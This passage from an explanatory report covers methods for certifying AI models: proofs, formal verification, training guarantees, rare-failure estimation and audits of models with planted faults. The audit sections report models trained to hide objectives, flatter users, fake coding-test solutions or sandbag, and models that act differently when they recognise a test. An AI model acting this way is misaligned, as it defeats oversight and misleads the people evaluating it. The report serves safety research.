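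The cubic calculation settles individual cases before averaging them. In principle, a developer could use it to list the inputs on which a model is certainly right, and accept only those inputs.

### Ablation with the worst possible value

Gross and colleagues describe such proofs as *pessimal* (worst possible) *ablation*. They also tried ordinary ablation, setting the part of the attention scores that depends on position to zero, and average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This suggests that the part doesn't matter much, but it only shows what happens when the part is zero.

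In a proof, researchers give the unexplained part of a model whichever of its possible values does the most harm. Suppose the explained part gives the right answer a lead of at least 5 points over every other answer, and the unexplained part can change that lead by anything from −3 to +3. An experimenter who sets the unexplained part to zero sees a lead of at least 5, which demonstrates that the model is right for that one value. Setting it to the worst value still leaves a lead of at least 2, which guarantees that the model is right for every value the unexplained part can take.

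The drawback is that the worst values may never occur together. If the unexplained part ranged from −6 to +6, this proof would fail, even if −6 occurred only on inputs where the lead was 20. A researcher who understands the model better may know which values occur together and can use that in the proof.

For example, suppose one part of a model contributes 10y and another contributes −9y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The lowest possible total is −0.1. Minimising each part separately gives 0 and −9.1, so the bound on the total is −9.1, which is too low because it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 1 in the second. Moving the −9y into the first part leaves y there, with a minimum of 0, and z in the second part, with a minimum of −0.1. The bound is then −0.1, which is exact. Gross and colleagues used a version of this trick in the sub-cubic proof, and without it the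 proven accuracy falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

### Small errors that add up

The attention scores in these models come from multiplying four matrices. The strongest pattern in the product, which gives larger numbers more weight, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest loses little. But when the researchers simplified each matrix before multiplying, they had to assume that the four small errors combined in the worst way. This made their limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial. Another proof bounded the leftovers from a different part of the model too crudely and guaranteed correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

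More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general formula for how the largest possible error grows from one layer to the next:

εₗ ≤ Kεₗ₋₁ + δ

Here εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify an incoming error, and δ is the new error each layer adds. If K is 2 and δ is 0.01, the limit after 30 layers is about 10.7 million. In a real network, many of these errors would probably point in different directions and partly cancel, but a proof can use this cancellation only if someone can show why it must happen.

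Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. They suggest researchers might replace worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about typical cases. This could make larger models manageable, but the result would no longer cover every input.

### Work on larger models since 2024

Writing each proof by hand also limits the method. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for many layers. Since training produces the crosscoder, the same procedure could in principle work for any model. So far the resulting bounds are vacuous for a whole model, meaning they guarantee nothing useful, but they give some information within a single MLP layer, which processes each token separately.

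Interactions between features are one source of error, because a layer may respond differently to two features together than to each alone. The researchers trained crosscoders to reduce these interactions in a small model that writes children's stories. The strongest feature's average share of the total input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoders reconstructed the activations almost as well as before.

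Other researchers try to prove something about one explanation instead of the whole model. *BlockCert* (2025) starts from a chosen set of prompts, extracts a mechanism from each block of a transformer, and gives each mechanism an explicit certificate. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a finding from one input, such as which tokens an attention head attends to most, and certifies that it holds for a bounded set of small changes to that input.

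Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether sparse autoencoders remain accurate when someone rewords a prompt. In their example, a safety auditor sees from a model's active features that a request is about growing a pathogen culture. A small rewording that keeps the same meaning makes the features suggest workplace culture instead, and the auditor lets the request through.

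To rule out large errors, they prove statements of the form

for every h in R: ‖h − SAE(h)‖ ≤ δ

R is a continuous region of activations that includes those from reworded prompts, SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h, and δ is an upper limit on the error in any single number. For one layer of GPT-2, training the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20. This is probably partly because GPT-2 itself isn't robust, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

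Each of these proofs covers one layer. Ladner and Althoff had to build R separately for each layer from the activations of example prompts, because current tools can't follow a set of prompts through the entire model. A reworded prompt that nobody considered could therefore produce an activation outside R.

Proofs that are too weak for certification can still help researchers choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, both apparently valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge such cases, because a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound for the same amount of calculation. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this in their own models. In later work on networks that had learned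 group operations, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

### The networks that verification tools can handle

Software can also prove properties of networks that nobody understands, a method called formal verification. The most successful tools calculate limits on every value in the network for a whole range of inputs at once. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates new limits for each.

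*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool in the field's annual competition solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, giving 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks varied greatly in size.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence's paraphrases get the same label |
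| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets set rules over ranges of five measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixels change |

The last row makes the tools look more powerful than they are, because it covers only 18 problems, some of which allow just one pixel to change. The vision transformers better show what the tools can do with the architecture behind language models, but their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The largest chat model in the refusal experiments had 72 billion weights, nearly a million times as many as the vision transformers.

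Most of these properties are also local. They extend a test result from one image to slightly altered copies of it, but don't cover unfamiliar images. One exception is a set of problems that requires a proof for every state a control system can be in, but the networks involved have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to chatbot safety. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. But each classifier receives only 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

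Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but verification still fails for many inputs. One image classifier trained this way labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. A leading tool, given up to 1,000 seconds per image, could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the label stayed correct when pixels changed by up to 2/255.

The tools can have bugs. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. The organisers would like every tool to eventually produce proofs that others can check. Progress may speed up now that AI can write these tools. Researchers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second with 3,108 problems solved.

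When a network fails on some inputs, a certifier might want a list of all the regions where it is safe, so that the operator could restrict the network to those. Producing this list is even harder than looking for one failure. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, point out that the task is #P-hard. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, whereas NP problems involve deciding whether any exist. Counting is at least as hard, because the count also shows whether there are any solutions. Marzari and colleagues therefore use sampling to estimate the safe regions, and their guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

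### No formal definition of deception

Even a perfect verification tool would need a precise statement to prove. That statement is easy to write for Gross and colleagues' models, because the right answer is the largest number in the input. Their method works for any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification", but nobody has one for deception.

Defining deception as producing a false sentence would include fiction and honest mistakes, and leave out statements that are true but misleading. We could add that the model must believe the sentence is false and intend the user to believe it, but then we would have to define belief and intention in terms of the model's activations. That would require finding the right features and labelling them correctly, which attempts to list a model's features haven't managed to do.

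A developer could use a second network to classify answers as deceptive or not, and try to prove that it never flags one. But the proof would cover only the classifier's outputs, so it would still be valid if the classifier missed every lie. Wei and colleagues avoid the need for a definition by comparing a model with a trusted one, but no language model has proved trustworthy enough for this. A developer could use an earlier version of the model as the reference, but the model could then be certified despite any dangerous behaviour that the two versions share.

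Some safety rules are easy to state exactly, such as that a model must never issue a particular command for deleting files. But a simple filter on the output can enforce such a rule without any proof about the model.

### Guarantees about what training produces

A developer could instead try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model. This would give a certifier a reason to think hidden dangers are unlikely, which a control demonstration doesn't.

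*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes an argument of this kind for a proposed system that estimates the probability that statements are true. The system's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data and some starting assumptions. The data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor would learn to explain what people say rather than imitate it. The predictor is disinterested in the sense that training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

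A separate guardrail withholds an answer if, by the predictor's own estimate, releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harmful event by too much. A predictor is dangerous if, despite the guardrail, using it raises the odds of that event by more than a set limit compared with never answering. To get past the guardrail, such a predictor would usually have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.

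The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ k × r

If we sort randomly initialised predictors into groups with a similar training loss, which measures how far they are from the target, r is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. The factor k is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most k × r. The proof takes only a few lines, because this limit holds within every group and therefore for all the groups together. If r were one in a trillion and k were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The limit is useful only if k and r are small enough.

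Bengio and colleagues argue that r is tiny because harm of this kind requires so many matching errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before serious harm results. If each error occurs in 1% of predictors and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends almost entirely on it. If a single fault caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors had that fault, the share would be 1%.

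Bengio and colleagues argue that k is small because training doesn't favour dangerous predictors if it never rewards consequences. This condition excludes reinforcement learning towards outcomes in the world, so the argument doesn't apply to chat models whose developers reward answers that people like. They also acknowledge that a model's behaviour is a difficult way to test whether its training met the condition, and they haven't yet provided an algorithm for separating claims from facts in the data.

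The paper acknowledges that the theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, or agents built on top of the predictor. The theorem measures danger by the ideal reasoner's probabilities, so it can't show that the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. Even with a perfect predictor, it has to assume separately that the guardrail would keep total risk within the limit, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to something harmful.

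The specification problem also remains, because someone has to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here, because only the guardrail and the analysis depend on it and training never uses it.

Nobody can calculate k or r directly in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with a similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but Bengio and colleagues accept that a search can't certify the claim on its own.

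## What it means to search and find nothing

The more likely a search is to find something that is there, the stronger the evidence of absence when it finds nothing. A look around a living room is enough to rule out an elephant, but it is very weak evidence that there are no fleas. When auditors find no hidden fault in a model, the value of that result depends mainly on the detection rate, the share of faulty models in which that kind of examination finds the fault.

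### Updating on a clean result

Suppose a certifier thinks, before anyone examines a model, that there is a 10% chance it has a hidden fault. The examination has a detection rate of d and never raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a fault after a clean result:

P(fault | clean) = 0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

If 100 of 1,000 such models are faulty and d is 30%, the examination catches 30 faulty models and passes the other 970 models, 70 of which are faulty. A model that passes therefore has a 70 in 970 chance of being faulty, or 7.2%.

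| Detection rate | Faulty models caught | Faulty models passed | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 7.2% |
| 75% | 75 | 25 | 2.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 0.11% |

If an examination catches a fraction d of faults, a clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − d, so the remaining chance of a fault also depends on the starting chance. With a starting chance of 50% instead of 10%, an examination that catches 75% of faults still leaves a 20% chance of one. Nobody has a good way to measure the starting chance for a new kind of model.

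The detection rate is usually uncertain too. If it is equally likely to be 30% or 99%, the examination misses 35.5% of faults on average, and the chance of a fault after a clean result is 3.8%. That is more than thirty times the chance if the examination were known to catch 99% of faults.

A second examination helps only if it catches faults that the first one missed. If two examinations each catch 75% of faults and miss them independently, finding nothing in either leaves a 0.7% chance of a fault. If both miss the same faults, the chance stays at 2.7%, as it was after the first examination.

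False alarms also make a clean result weaker evidence. If an examination flags a share d of faulty models and a share f of sound ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is faulty by (1 − d)/(1 − f). If it flags half of each, this ratio is 1, so a clean result is no evidence that the model is sound.

### A million tests without a failure

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent random prompts produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million prompts, this chance is 5% when p is about 3 in a million, and smaller when p is higher. After a million trials without a failure, a statistician can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million. More generally, the 95% upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

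A rate of 3 in a million still permits 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the tester would need three billion clean trials. Bounded certificates, which allow a few failures, therefore require a great deal of testing when the permitted rate is very low.

The chance that the same million prompts will reveal a fault depends on how often the fault appears. They would almost certainly reveal a fault that appears on one prompt in 100,000. They have about a 10% chance of revealing one that appears on one prompt in ten million, and a 0.1% chance if it appears on one in a billion. The chance of finding model B's one secret prompt in 10⁴⁷ is practically zero.

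The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader recognises every failure. A million rewordings of the same fifty questions may provide little more evidence than fifty trials. If the grader recognises only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in a million.

Engineers met these limits long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

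Butler and Finelli also examined the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after programmers removed the first bug to 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Butler and Finelli quote the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, who wrote that even if a system achieved such reliability, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time".

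Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also see the main difficulty as showing that a system is dependable enough. Ultrahigh dependability requirements are often at or beyond the state of the art, more often because nobody can show that a system meets them than because nobody can build one that does. Industrial standards have not removed the problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while accepting that such tests can rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

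Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that fast testing can work for systems that receive few inputs. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only about 16 months of testing. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day. Someone also has to judge each answer, which can take longer than producing it.

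### When use differs from testing

The rule of three applies only to prompts that arise in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice whenever a prompt mentions two particular medicines together, and one test prompt in ten million mentions both. A million tests would probably find no failures. If a pharmacy then adopts the model and one customer in a thousand asks about both medicines, the failure rate will be 10,000 times the rate for test prompts, even though the model is the same and the test result was correct for the prompts it covered.

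Attackers can raise the failure rate much further by sharing prompts that work. Finding no failures also means little if the model recognises tests and behaves well only in them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes this case as particularly challenging. It is already a practical concern, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that leading models can behave differently during evaluations.

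Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a range of inputs wide enough to give every input the model might receive in use a nonzero probability. If a model misbehaves only in a particular situation, the tests would then have some chance of including that situation. However, the dangerous inputs might be extremely rare in so wide a range, and ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both almost always produce no failures. Testers would need a way to estimate the probability of failures they have never seen.

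### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A tester can estimate a rare failure rate by making failures more common in the test and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model fails on half of the prompts that contain a certain word and on no others, and one ordinary prompt in a million contains it. The true failure rate is 0.5 in a million. A tester writes 1,000 prompts, puts the word in half of them and sees 250 failures. Prompts with the word are 500,000 times as common in this test as in ordinary use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The total is 0.0005 failures per 1,000 prompts, which equals the true rate. This technique, called importance sampling, works only if the tester finds the word.

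Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating the probability of a rare event on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The event was the model choosing a particular token as its next word. The inputs were eight kinds of random token strings, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. To learn the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

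The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely, using gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. A second approach, which involved no such search, split each of the model's final activations into two parts, assumed that the parts varied independently, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the token.

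Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the second approach because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an example. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

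A follow-up showed how much the results depend on the scoring. Wu and Hilton's measure of error couldn't handle estimates of zero, and many of the estimates were zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a developer would not have those probabilities, which are what the developer is trying to estimate. They report that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest events and returns zero, while the method that recombines activations tends to overestimate their probabilities.

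Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into steps. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, then one in ten million passes all seven. A tester can estimate each step from a modest sample. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate in two of the three models than recombining activations, and the two methods nearly tied in the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombining activations could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A certifier would usually prefer overestimates, since estimating zero for a real danger is the worst mistake an estimator can make.

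All these experiments concern single tokens, which a developer could block, and inputs whose tokens are chosen independently. Real failures involve long answers or sequences of actions.

Jones and colleagues studied something closer to real use. A chat model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses a hundred times might still succeed on the next attempt. They measured each prompt's chance of drawing out a harmful answer and looked at how the highest chances grew with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the chance that only one prompt in n exceeds, they found that approximately

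−log₁₀ Q(n) = C / nᵏ

where C and k are constants that a developer can fit to the ten highest values in a test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of success (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Each tenfold increase in n divides the exponent by 1.5, so the formula predicts that one prompt in 100,000 has at least a 1.7% chance. A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts, and saw no harmful answer, would have reason to expect one after release.

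Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 prompts would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

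Many weak prompts can add up to a large risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt worked reliably.

The forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. They checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the number of prompts in the test. No such forecast could catch a fault like Model B's. The method relies on the worst prompts being extreme cases of something that varies gradually across all prompts, and Model B shows no such gradual trend before someone enters the secret prompt.

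### Estimating from a model's structure

Someone who could read model B's weights could calculate the chance that all ten tokens match without relying on a trend or running the model. Each token has a one-in-50,000 chance of matching, so the chance for all ten is about 10⁻⁴⁷.

ARC hopes to make such calculations for networks that no person can read. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a catastrophe occurs only if three independent conditions hold, and each holds once in a million inputs. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. Multiplying is valid only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one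 in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

The post proposes a *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. People might find the explanation as incomprehensible as the network, but only the algorithm has to use it. In this respect the plan differs from attempts to list a model's features and label them in words.

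Suppose ARC's ideal algorithm has an explanation suggesting that a network's average output is 0, and it then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would estimate an average of 1. The algorithm would count only those 100 inputs as 1 and keep its estimate of 0 for all the others, because it has no structural reason to treat the tested inputs as representative of the rest. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, and the algorithm would need that explanation to change its estimate for the untested inputs.

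ARC carried out the plan for the simplest case, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). MLPs are plain networks without attention. The algorithm starts from the averages and variances of the inputs, then uses the weights to calculate the averages, variances and more complex correlations of the activations in each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

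The advantage was especially large for rare events. The algorithm estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs. Sampling that many inputs is useless for estimating probabilities much below one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, about two in a million.

These networks were untrained, however, so they contained no faults to find. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a plainer account of the work by Jacob Hilton's team at ARC, compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Complex correlations that the algorithm ignores can become important through training, so the algorithm would need advice about which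 ones to follow, updated at each training step. Nobody has yet worked out how to produce this advice.

ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. If this works, it could detect a model that behaves well on every training input but would cause a catastrophe if given the opportunity. The method would still require a mathematically precise test for what counts as a catastrophe, and proofs about deception would need an equally precise test for deception.

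### Searches for planted faults

The detection rate for faults that random testing would miss has to come from experience. Researchers can gain some of that experience by deliberately training a fault into a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

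Three of the four teams found the fault, which matches the 75% detection rate in the table above, but four teams are far too few to establish that rate. If the teams' results were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%. A certifier who initially put the chance of a fault at 10% could then put it anywhere from 8% to less than 0.1% after a clean result. All four teams also looked for the same fault in the same model, so the result shows how often teams find that fault, not how many kinds of fault a team would find.

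A team that knows the answer can't repeat the exercise, so to run more trials, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour to some models through documents describing it and to others through example conversations, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models disclosing it when asked.

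The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged at least one of them correct. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The last column of this table starts from a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour and shows the chance that would remain after a search found nothing, if each success rate were a detection rate and there were no false alarms.

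| Investigation | Success rate | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Best tool, easiest group of models | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Average of all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

With the best tool, a second language model wrote varied opening passages, the target model continued each one as plain text, and the investigator read the results. This method used only the target's output, not its internals. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also generated many varied prompts.

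Tools that read or altered the model's activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points in the two groups trained more effectively against confessing. Steering the target towards honesty had the lowest success rate, at 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

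Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but sometimes made a large difference. One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of the model, the investigator found this in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in eight of 16 with an autoencoder that showed features for AI governance and regulation. With two of the tools that generate prompts, the investigator found it in 15 of 16.

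These figures measure the investigator as well as the tools. In another model, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, which were closely related to the planted habit of faking solutions to coding tests, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the habit. When it had a basic version of the text-continuation tool, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its attempts. A more capable investigator might find much more in the same evidence, so the low scores don't show that the activations lacked the information.

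An average over 14 behaviours also hides large differences between them. The investigator's overall success rate fell to 30.9% when it read results from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations. Yet with Petri it found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 by conversation alone. It found a strong concern about animal welfare less often with Petri, in 37 attempts compared with 60 without. A certifier therefore needs a detection rate for the kind of fault that matters, because a high average might come mostly from faults like flattery that anyone would notice.

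AuditBench also doesn't test whether an investigator can decide that a model is sound, which a certifier has to do. Every model in it has a planted fault, and the investigator only has to name that fault. The investigator gets ten guesses per attempt, which would produce many false alarms if someone treated each guess as a finding. The last column of the table is therefore optimistic.

### An exercise with sound models included

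Taylor and colleagues describe an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran in 2025 to find out whether auditors can detect sandbagging. A model is sandbagging when it hides its true abilities during a test. Some of the models in the exercise were not sandbagging. Detecting it matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

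A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests even though the team could show that they were able to do better, and the other three were benign. A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models, read their answers and examine their activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

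The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It flagged all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers, so the only model it cleared was a sandbagger. In the second phase it caught the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Questioning had worked fairly well in an easier trial round, although one sandbagger went undetected then too.

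Examining activations was more useful here than in AuditBench. Probes detected deception in one sandbagging model on many of the tests, and Taylor and colleagues judged them much more effective than questioning. But the probes also raised false alarms on benign models, and the blue team struggled to decide how much to trust them. One possible reason for the difference is that many of AuditBench's behaviours show up in ordinary conversation, while a model that hides an ability may give answers that look just like those of a weaker model.

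Training was the most effective method. After a single correct demonstration of a test question, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability on that test. Some benign models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training before a test to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone can detect it.

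After the game, the two teams tried further methods together, including sparse autoencoders, and some of these methods looked promising. By then everyone knew which models were sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues warn that success under those conditions is weak evidence that the blue team could have won. They also decline to calculate a detection rate because there were only ten models in both rounds and one blue team.

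### Planted faults and natural ones

The main weakness of all these exercises is that a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to expect planted faults to be easier to find, which is that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, while a fault that develops throughout training might be spread more widely. If so, the measured detection rates are too high, especially for methods that look inside the model.

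Taylor and colleagues give reasons why sandbagging that arises without deliberate training could be easier or harder to detect than the kind they tested. Their red team trained models directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might, which could make the sandbagging harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might reveal them in written reasoning, which the red team's models did not do. But it might also adapt to the auditors and resist them, which the red team's models could not do. The finding that training can restore hidden abilities may be especially fragile, because a planted habit of underperforming could be easier to remove than one that serves a model's own goals.

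Planting a fault doesn't remove the faults that were already there. Someone investigating an AuditBench model might find a real problem that came from the original Llama model, and the scoring would count it as a wrong guess.

Researchers who run these exercises can reply that no better figures exist. To measure the detection rate for natural faults, someone would need a collection of models reliably known to have hidden natural faults. Anyone training a detector faces the same shortage of known cases. Without planted faults, a certifier would have to guess the detection rate, and people who have just finished a long, careful search may well guess too high. The blue team's experience suggests how wrong such guesses can be.

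This reply is a good reason to run the exercises, but it doesn't justify using their average as the rate for natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing methods on models with many kinds of training, because nobody knows which kind best resembles future models. In their tests, a tool that found 86.6% of faults in one group of models gave little or no advantage in another. A certifier who can't tell which group a new model resembles should give serious weight to the weaker result.

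Poor results are easier to interpret than good ones. If a method often misses one kind of planted fault, nobody can claim that it catches 99% of faults of every kind. A perfect score would support that claim only if the test included enough faults. By the rule of three, auditors would have to find about 300 independent planted faults without missing any to show with 95% confidence that they miss at most 1%. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 different behaviours, so a method that found all 14 could still miss about one kind of fault in five.

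## What developers conclude about released models

Nobody knows how often an assessment would catch a natural fault in a new model, but developers still have to decide whether to release it. Their published documents describe the evidence they used and how strong a conclusion they drew from it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a document describing the model's abilities and test results, contains a detailed attempt to use evidence from inside a model. Sonnet 4.5 did very well in tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers would not want. But its responses often included remarks that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, to see whether the behaviour got worse.

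### Suppressing awareness of being tested

The researchers first looked for signs that training had strengthened the awareness. With sparse autoencoders, they found features that had become more active on the tests as training went on, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4 by choosing each token from altered scores:

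s = s_new + α(s_new − s_old)

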